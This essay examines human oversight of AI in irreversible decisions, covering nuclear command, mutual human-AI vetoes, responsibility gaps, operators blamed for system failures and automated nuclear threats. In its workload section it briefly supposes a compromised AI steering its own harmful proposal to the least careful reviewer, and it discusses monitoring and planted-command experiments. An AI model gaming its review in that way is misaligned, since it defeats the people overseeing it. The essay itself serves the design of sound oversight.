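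Nuclear forces use two-person rules to stop a disturbed or disloyal officer from launching alone. In American missile crews, two officers must turn keys at the same time. The rationale is strong, but no public data show how often the rule has stopped anyone. The rule offers much less protection against a mistaken order, because both officers receive the same message and have trained to obey it.

A second source of data can give a reviewer grounds to doubt the first. American early warning uses satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket, and ground radars, which detect the rocket itself, an approach called dual phenomenology. Sunlight on clouds can cause a false alarm in an infrared sensor but not in a radar. The evidence for this measure is historical, mainly from 1979 and 1980, when officers compared data from different sensors. It is consistent with the earlier calculation about a second,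 independent alarm. The drawback is that reviewers must wait several minutes for a missile to rise into a radar's view.

AI could unintentionally undo this separation. If one program combines the satellite and radar data into a single assessment, a fault in that program can distort the evidence from both. The reviewer needs at least one display that bypasses the program, as the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command had in 1979.

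### Workload, freedom to refuse and outside reviews

The evidence for limiting how many decisions each person reviews is mixed. The Anthropic testers' catch rate fell by more than two-thirds over a long session, but Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) found no such decline in English breast screening. Two specialists read each batch of mammograms, and for about half of 1.2 million women, the second read the batch in the opposite order so that the two would not be tired at the same point. This made no significant difference to how many cancers they found. Trained specialists with a manageable workload may therefore sustain their concentration much better than people clicking through permission requests.

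Choosing which cases deserve attention may matter more than a uniform limit. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. Kristina Lång and colleagues reported on a similar approach in 2023, in a Swedish trial with 80,000 women. An AI sent the riskiest mammograms to two radiologists and most of the rest to one. With 44% less reading work, the radiologists found 244 cancers, compared with 203 under the usual double reading. But a compromised AI that assigns cases could send its own harmful proposal to the least careful reviewer, so some cases should go to full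 review at random.

Reviewers must also be free to refuse. The European Data Protection Supervisor describes a Polish system that sorted unemployed people into categories from 2014 to 2019. Staff could formally override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, targets for the number of debt notices led staff to issue them without proper review. These cases are good evidence that pressure can make human review ineffective. There is less evidence on how much protecting dissenters improves decisions. Airlines have long trained junior crew to challenge captains. In 2001, Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of such training and found that it generally improved behaviour in the cockpit, but they could not establish that it prevented accidents.

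The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra effort. A form that requires a written justification to refuse but only a click to approve therefore favours approval, even if nobody intends it to.

Nuclear fail-safe reviews are comprehensive, independent and periodic checks of the whole system, rather than of single decisions, for ways a weapon could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. The United States held one in the early 1990s. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) argues that every nuclear-armed state now needs one that covers AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that testing can validate them, but AI weakens both assumptions. AI may also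 enter through intelligence analysis or cyber operations, which are outside the command system that official pledges cover. The paper gives reasons for holding these reviews but no measurement of their effect on the risk of war. Their main attraction is that reviewers have months to work, so they could trace a shared data feed that an officer with only minutes would miss.

### A veto for the person and a veto for the AI

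An organisation could build several of these measures into a *mutual veto*, under which a person and an AI must both agree before an irreversible act can start. The person would first examine evidence that the AI had not selected or summarised, and record a decision. The AI would assess the case separately. Silence from either would count as a refusal. They could reopen the case if new evidence arrived, but the AI could not overturn the person's refusal by argument alone.

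If a reviewer's doubt counted as a refusal, human review would stop more wrong actions than the experiments on accuracy suggest. In Agudo and colleagues' experiment, one group made their own judgment before seeing the AI's. After seeing a wrong assessment from the AI, only 43% of this group gave the right answer, but 86% declined to endorse the wrong one, many by choosing a middle option. The same rule would also block many sound actions, because people who judged first were often wrong or unsure when the AI was right.

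| Failure | Would a mutual veto stop the wrongful act? |
|---|---|
| The AI misreads the evidence or is compromised | Yes, if the person has separate evidence and refuses |
| The person panics, misjudges or acts with malice | Yes, if the AI refuses and the person cannot alter or bypass it |
| The same false data mislead both | No |
| The person approves without examining the case | Only if the AI refuses |
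| A superior can override either refusal | Not if the superior is the one making the error |

Nobody appears to have tested a full mutual veto on irreversible decisions. The closest test is Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, in which the testers' veto would have added almost nothing to the classifier's. Those testers were approving routine requests, so the result is evidence against adding a careless human veto to routine work. It is of little use for judging a veto over a few grave decisions a year, where the human and the AI would each have separate evidence.

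The price is that each judge's wrongful refusals add to the other's. If the person wrongly refuses a share *h* of justified acts and the AI a share *a*, and they err independently, then

share of justified acts blocked = 1 − (1 − h)(1 − a)

If the human and the AI each have a 5% chance of wrongly blocking a launch, and their errors are independent, the combined chance is 9.75%. This may be tolerable for a nuclear deterrent, because a 90% chance of retaliation would hardly reassure an attacker. Sabotage is a greater worry, because an enemy who could disable the AI could block retaliation altogether. A state that feared this might give its commanders a way to bypass the veto, but a commander who was wrong could use it too. One compromise would be to let the AI's veto lapse only after separate sensors had confirmed nuclear explosions on the state's territory, leaving the decision to people.

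A mutual veto does not suit urgent acts that prevent harm. An automatic system for avoiding ground collisions would be useless if it needed an unconscious pilot's consent, and a doctor treating a patient who has stopped breathing should not have to wait for software to agree. In these cases, as with flood sirens below a failing dam, either the person or the software should be able to start the protective act alone. Either a monitor or an engineer could likewise halt an AI training run.

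Missile defence is the hardest case because firing wrongly can destroy a friendly aircraft, while holding fire against a real missile can kill the defending crew. A mutual veto would not have saved the British Tornado in 2003, because the Patriot software and its crew both misidentified the aircraft for the same reason, its missing reply to an identification signal.

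## Legitimacy and accountability as reasons to require a human decision

Some supporters of human-decision requirements would keep them even if AI made fewer mistakes than people. They believe that a state owes those it kills or imprisons a decision by a human who can be held accountable, so evidence that human reviewers catch few errors does not refute their view. Their view does depend on the assumptions that nobody would be accountable for an AI's decision and that a human decision-maker would be held accountable in practice, both of which critics dispute.

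### The responsibility gap

People usually blame a machine's manufacturer or operator for the harm it does, because the manufacturer or operator could have known how it would behave. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that it would be unfair to hold either responsible when the machine learns, because neither can predict what such a machine will do. Society could stop using these machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility will not cover some of the harm they do.

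The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that decides to bomb soldiers who have clearly surrendered, and argues that nobody could fairly be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose wrong targets, the commander who sent it did not choose this target, and punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control but are too immature to bear full responsibility. He concludes that using these weapons is wrong, because a just war requires that somebody can fairly take responsibility for each death. On this view, accepting responsibility is part of the respect that an army owes even to its enemies.

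Pope Leo XIV (2026) made a similar argument in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address of 30 October. He opposed giving AI systems rights or legal personhood because this could obscure human responsibility and leave injured people facing "a faceless entity". He said that decisions about human life, liberty and the use of force must always remain under human control that is "effective, informed and responsible". His May 2026 encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, goes further and, as quoted by the American bishops' conference (USCCB), states that nobody may entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems", because moral judgment involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person.

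The Pope's conditions exclude much of what is now called human control. An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds is not exercising effective or informed control. The demand for recognition is even harder to meet. A human decision makes this kind of respect possible but does not guarantee it, because someone who approves a name on a list or turns a key in a missile silo never encounters the people who will die.

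It is also unclear to whom the decision-maker should be accountable. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research on human oversight concentrates on the professional who uses the AI, when it should ask whether the person affected can understand and question the decision. People in the path of a missile cannot appeal as a prisoner facing execution can, and most of them had no vote in choosing the leader who fired it.

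### Holding the deployers responsible

The simplest reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that responsibility can rest with whoever decided to use the machine. An army may be unable to predict a system's next mistake but still know its error rate. If tests show that 10% of the people it marks as militants are civilians, a commander who attacks 1,000 people it has marked can expect about 100 of them to be civilians. The commander cannot claim that their deaths were unforeseeable just because nobody knew in advance who they would be. Many legal systems already treat knowingly taking an unjustified risk as a form of guilt.

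Courts have also refused to let organisations blame their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The sum was only a few hundred dollars, but the ruling upheld the principle the Pope wants to protect.

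This reply works best when the deployer was careless. Suppose that an army tests a system thoroughly and uses it only where it makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do, but it still kills a family. The government can pay compensation even if nobody is guilty, as an employer may have to pay for an accident that was nobody's fault. Some philosophers would say that a gap remains because nobody deserves blame. A human decision would not always close that gap, because nobody deserves blame when a careful soldier makes an honest mistake either.

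Requiring a human decision does not guarantee that anyone will answer for the result. The United States disciplined nobody for shooting down Iran Air Flight 655. The captain of the Vincennes, the ship that shot it down, later received a medal for his service in command, although Washington agreed in 1996 to compensate the victims' families. Nine months after the strike on the school in Minab, the Pentagon had still not published its investigation, even though it insists that people made the decision. Secrecy and political protection can prevent accountability even when everyone involved is human, and an AI would add the difficulty of working out how the system reached its decision.

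Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes the encyclical's proposal to define responsibility "clearly at every stage", from the designers to those who rely on the system. This spreads responsibility more widely than a rule that a person must take the final action. The proposal could also, in principle, be satisfied without a person approving each individual act.

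### Blaming the nearest person

Requiring a human decision can appear to provide accountability while making the wrong person accountable. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how the public and the press blame an operator for the failure of a system that the operator could barely control. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator similarly takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

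One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The operators had no direct reading of an important water level and relied on the level in another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. This made the accident worse, but the managers had known for weeks about the clogged equipment that started it, and the designers had built a control room that hid the problem. Two weeks later the Los Angeles Times reported "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

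The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, is a less clear case. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. Elish accepts that the crew should have known how to recover. But two of the pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, and the stall warning was misleading. It stopped when the nose was extremely high and started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus already knew about the icing and had begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft, but American news reports mostly emphasised the pilots.

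Aviation rules encourage this outcome. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, no matter how little of the flight they control. Regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the pilot then fails, the failure is officially the pilot's alone.

The case that has since become the standard example was still unresolved when Elish wrote. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Uber's software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while that software was driving. The safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road, had been looking down, apparently at a television programme. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment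 in 2023 and received three years of probation. She had plainly neglected her job, but the company had given one person a task that people do badly, according to decades of research.

The operator does not always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, a software fault caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give at least six patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not see the fault, and the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had been under way for months. Journalists and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its maker. Elish suggests that operators are most exposed to blame right after a dramatic accident, before anyone has examined the system.

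Events after two of the disasters described earlier fit this pattern. In 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the Überlingen collision went to the Zurich controller's home and killed him. Three years later a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company, three of them managers, over the controller's working conditions. An Iranian court sentenced the commander of the missile launcher that shot down the Ukrainian airliner to at least ten years in prison, and nine others to one to three years. Victims' families rejected the trial as a sham that spared senior officials. A few selected accidents cannot show how often the wrong person takes the blame, and the Swiss case shows that a careful investigation can correct a first impression of who was at fault. But an officer who must approve hundreds of machine recommendations a day has good reason to worry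 about being wrongly blamed.

### Oversight rules as cover for flawed systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and found that most people are unable to provide the oversight required. By reassuring the public, the policies also let agencies adopt flawed or controversial software that might otherwise meet resistance. When the software fails, agencies and vendors can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error.

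Before an agency adopted an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for that decision and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Under such a rule, anyone proposing a 20-second human review would have had to show first what share of errors it catches.

Reviewers with separate evidence and enough time have caught serious errors by algorithms, so it is too sweeping to assume that people cannot oversee them. The objection that human oversight offers false reassurance is harder to answer. A promise that a human will decide on any nuclear launch may make the public less likely to ask how much of the warning and intelligence behind that decision comes from AI. Public review of nuclear command would also be hard to arrange because nearly all the relevant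 details are secret, though legislative committees could do some of it in closed sessions.

Some defenders of human oversight would ask more of the person who approves a decision. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that outsiders cannot distinguish a considered approval from a rubber stamp unless the record includes a condition under which the decision would have been different. An officer approving a strike might write, "I would refuse if recent images showed civilian use." Anybody could later check whether such images existed and whether the officer had looked at them. The requirement is appealing because it makes the approver answerable for a reason, which a signature alone does not do. Lumbroso contrasts this with sentencing in Virginia, where judges saw a computed risk score and were free to depart from it. They did so in racially patterned ways, but did not have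 to record reasons that others could assess, so the pattern emerged only when economists analysed the totals years later. Lumbroso's positive examples come from his own software projects and don't show that the method would work under pressure.

### Whether people accept decisions more when a human takes them

Surveys fairly consistently find that people want humans involved in serious decisions. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two representative surveys of about 1,500 Swiss residents each, one from before the launch of ChatGPT and one from after. The share who found using AI in the decisions described "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and the share who wanted humans alone to decide rose from 18% to 26%. Greater familiarity with AI has not automatically made people more willing to let it decide, though most respondents still accepted some role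 for it.

People tend to resist algorithms most where morality is most obviously involved. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes in its review of earlier research that people often reject algorithms in medicine, criminal justice and the military even when the algorithm agrees with human judgment and gets good results. The main source for this is nine studies by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2018). Participants disliked machines making moral decisions partly because they thought machines could neither fully think nor feel. Limiting the machine to an advisory role was one of the more promising ways to reduce this dislike, but some remained.

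Other results make the effect of the stakes less certain. Theo Araujo and colleagues (2020) found that Dutch respondents often rated automated decisions in health, justice and the media as highly as those of human experts, or higher. Michael Horowitz reported in 2016 that Americans became much more willing to support autonomous weapons when told that the weapons would protect American troops, or that other countries were developing them. Public opposition in peacetime might therefore weaken during a war, when the decisions matter most.

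People seem to prefer human decision-makers partly because they believe humans are more accurate. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia (2022) asked Americans to rate the fairness of court proceedings before a human or an AI judge. Participants rated proceedings before the human judge as fairer, mostly because they expected a more accurate result and a more thorough examination of the case. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision that people could understand. If this holds generally, people should become more willing to accept AI decisions as they learn that the systems have become more accurate. The legitimacy argument would then depend more on performance than its supporters think.

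People may also accept nominal human involvement too easily. Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin (2022) asked Americans to rate the legitimacy of government decisions in short invented scenarios that varied the importance of the decision, the data and the procedure. Automated decisions seemed less legitimate when more was at stake. Adding a human made them seem more legitimate, even when the system was likely to make serious errors. This directly supports Green's worry, because the human's presence reassured people whether or not it protected them.

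It is unclear what the respondents would have thought of a 20-second check. Surveys usually mention a human reviewer without saying how long the review takes or how often it changes the decision, and people probably imagine a better review than the one in Anthropic's experiment. An agency that relies on this impression keeps public acceptance only until a journalist describes the real procedure. Researchers could test this by telling some participants the reviewer's actual catch rate and measuring how much of the added legitimacy remains.

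*AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) studied how people on the losing side respond to group decisions made with the help of AI. It suggests that their willingness to abide by a result depends less on whether they agree with it than on whether it seems justified and transparent. Several participants did not accept a majority vote as a justification, and others trusted the process only when they liked its result. Participants could vote and comment, so the study is more relevant to slow public decisions, such as whether to release a modified organism, than to a military strike.

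### Whether having to answer makes reviewers more careful

Accountability might reduce risk as well as satisfy a moral demand, if people check more carefully when they know they must justify themselves. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), a follow-up to their simulated flight experiment. They told some students that they would have to explain their performance afterwards, and varied which aspect they had to explain. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong recommendations than students who were not accountable. Accountability for other things, such as speed, did not have the same benefit.

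Professionals did not respond in the same way. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put experienced airline pilots in a similar simulation, and telling them they were accountable made no detectable difference. But pilots who already felt personally accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. The study had only about two dozen pilots, and those who felt accountable may simply have been more careful people. An organisation can assign responsibility more easily than it can make people feel responsible.

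Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 review of research on accountability explains some of these differences. People think more critically when they learn before deciding that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. If they learn of the requirement only after deciding, they defend what they have done. When they know the audience's views, they tend to adopt them. An officer whose superiors have ordered 1,000 strikes in a day knows what they want, so having to answer to them may not make the officer think more critically about each strike.

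It also matters whether people are accountable for their results or their methods. Welton Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 1,000 volunteers in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Those accountable for the accuracy of their forecasts did better than those accountable for following good methods, and both groups did better than people accountable for neither. But people can be held accountable for results only if someone knows the results. An army can learn whether a strike hit the right people by investigating afterwards. Nuclear warning officers have no such results for a real attack, so their superiors can judge only their methods, and may judge those badly. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for not keeping his logbook up to date during the alarm.

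Accountability can increase automation bias, because people who agreed with the machine have an excuse if the decision turns out to be wrong. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 American adults to imagine themselves as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. When the abnormality was a brain bleed, about 73% thought the radiologist had failed in a duty of care if an AI had detected it, compared with about 50% if the AI had missed it too. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to follow the AI's alarms even when they look false.

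The same incentive would be dangerous in a warning centre. An officer who dismisses a true alarm will be blamed for ignoring the computer, while one who passes on a false alarm has followed the rules. Superiors who want honest review have to protect people who overrule a machine for good reasons and turn out to be wrong, but few accountability rules do this. Protecting them would be easier in medicine, where hospitals can compare many such decisions, than in a job where one refusal may decide a war.

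### Accountability after a catastrophe

The threat of punishment influences people only if they expect to be alive and within reach of a court. The co-pilot who crashed the Germanwings aircraft died with his passengers. A president who believes hundreds of warheads are incoming has little reason to worry about a trial, and after a full nuclear exchange there may be no court, no records and few people left to demand an explanation. Accountability afterwards therefore provides almost no deterrence for the worst irreversible decision.

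Not every nuclear war would be total. If a leader used a single nuclear weapon against a country that had none, voters, judges and other governments would survive to respond, and that prospect might restrain the leader. Legislators can also hold officials to account for their preparations before a war, as Senators Hart and Goldwater did when they investigated the American false alarms. They could similarly scrutinize the officials who buy warning software, set the alert level or decide that one data feed is enough, since those decisions affect the risk of catastrophe.

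Responsibility may also restrain leaders before they act, which does not depend on anyone surviving to hold them to account. According to Human Rights Watch, both Pope Leo and his predecessor Francis have warned that handing lethal decisions to algorithms shields political and military leaders from the moral weight of what they do. In 1981 the Harvard law professor Roger Fisher proposed a way to increase that weight. Surgeons would implant the nuclear launch codes beside a volunteer's heart, and the president would have to kill the volunteer with a knife to get them. Fisher said that friends in the Pentagon were horrified because the president might then never launch.

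The best evidence that delegation weakens moral restraint comes from die-roll experiments by Nils Köbis and colleagues, in which participants could earn more by lying about the rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could instead give a machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, only 12% to 16% were honest. Not having to tell the machine to lie seems to have made it easier for them to let it lie. This is a reason to think a leader who sets goals for an autonomous system may permit things he or she would never order directly, although lying for small sums is very different from killing.

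The philosopher John Danaher (2022) sees some value in that relief. When every option is terrible, such as when doctors must decide which patient gets the last ventilator, having to choose can harm the people deciding without improving the decision. Danaher thinks it may sometimes be better to delegate such choices to a machine. His argument is plausible for unavoidable choices among patients but much weaker for launching missiles, because a leader can nearly always refrain, and anything that makes the order easier to give also makes war more likely.

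### Why a state might give up human control

The restraint people expect of a human leader also gives governments a reason to automate the decision. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when the other side could retaliate, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a state could make such a threat more believable by automating it, because the leader would no longer have to choose suicide when the moment came.

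A simple calculation shows how this works. A country gives in to a threat if

q × L > V

where q is the chance it sees that the threat will be carried out, L is the harm it would suffer and V is the value it places on standing firm. If a nuclear strike would be 200 times as bad as abandoning an ally, the country gives in once q exceeds 0.5%. Suppose that it sees a 0.2% chance that a human leader would go through with the threat. It stands firm. If an automated system raises the chance to 5%, it gives in. But if it misjudges the system, or stands firm anyway, the risk of nuclear war is 25 times as high as before.

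Schwartz and Horowitz tested the psychological part of this argument on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to Estonia's aid. In one version an automated system would carry out the threat, and in the other humans would decide whether to carry it out. Participants found the automated threat more credible and were more willing to back down.

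The first study may have exaggerated the difference by telling participants that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision, since real systems would probably include some way to override them. The researchers therefore removed this sentence from a second study, of about 1,060 members of the public in February 2024, and the results still supported their prediction, according to the preprint *Out of the Loop Again* (2025). Participants were responding to an imaginary crisis, whereas a real government could ask its intelligence agencies whether the system existed and whether the Russian leadership could switch it off. Such a threat also works only if the other side knows about it. The Soviet Union kept its semi-automatic Perimeter system secret, and Schwartz and Horowitz regard it as a defensive system meant to guarantee retaliation.

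Politicians in the experiment found the automated threat more credible because they expected a person to be more likely to hold back. That expectation seems reasonable when the decision is whether to start a nuclear war over Estonia. They may be wrong, since most participants in the Nuclear Biscuit launched, but those participants believed that missiles were already coming.

An agreement to leave the decision to humans would spare nuclear powers a competition to automate their threats. This reason for requiring human decisions has little to do with accuracy or blame. If one power could gain by automating its threats, its rivals would be tempted to follow, and each would then depend on the others' software never making a mistake. SIPRI warns that states may remain inclined to integrate AI more deeply for strategic advantage, even while they discuss keeping people involved. The agreement would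 be hard to enforce, because it is harder for inspectors to tell whether software has replaced an officer than to count missiles, and a state making an automated threat would be breaking its promise openly and on purpose.
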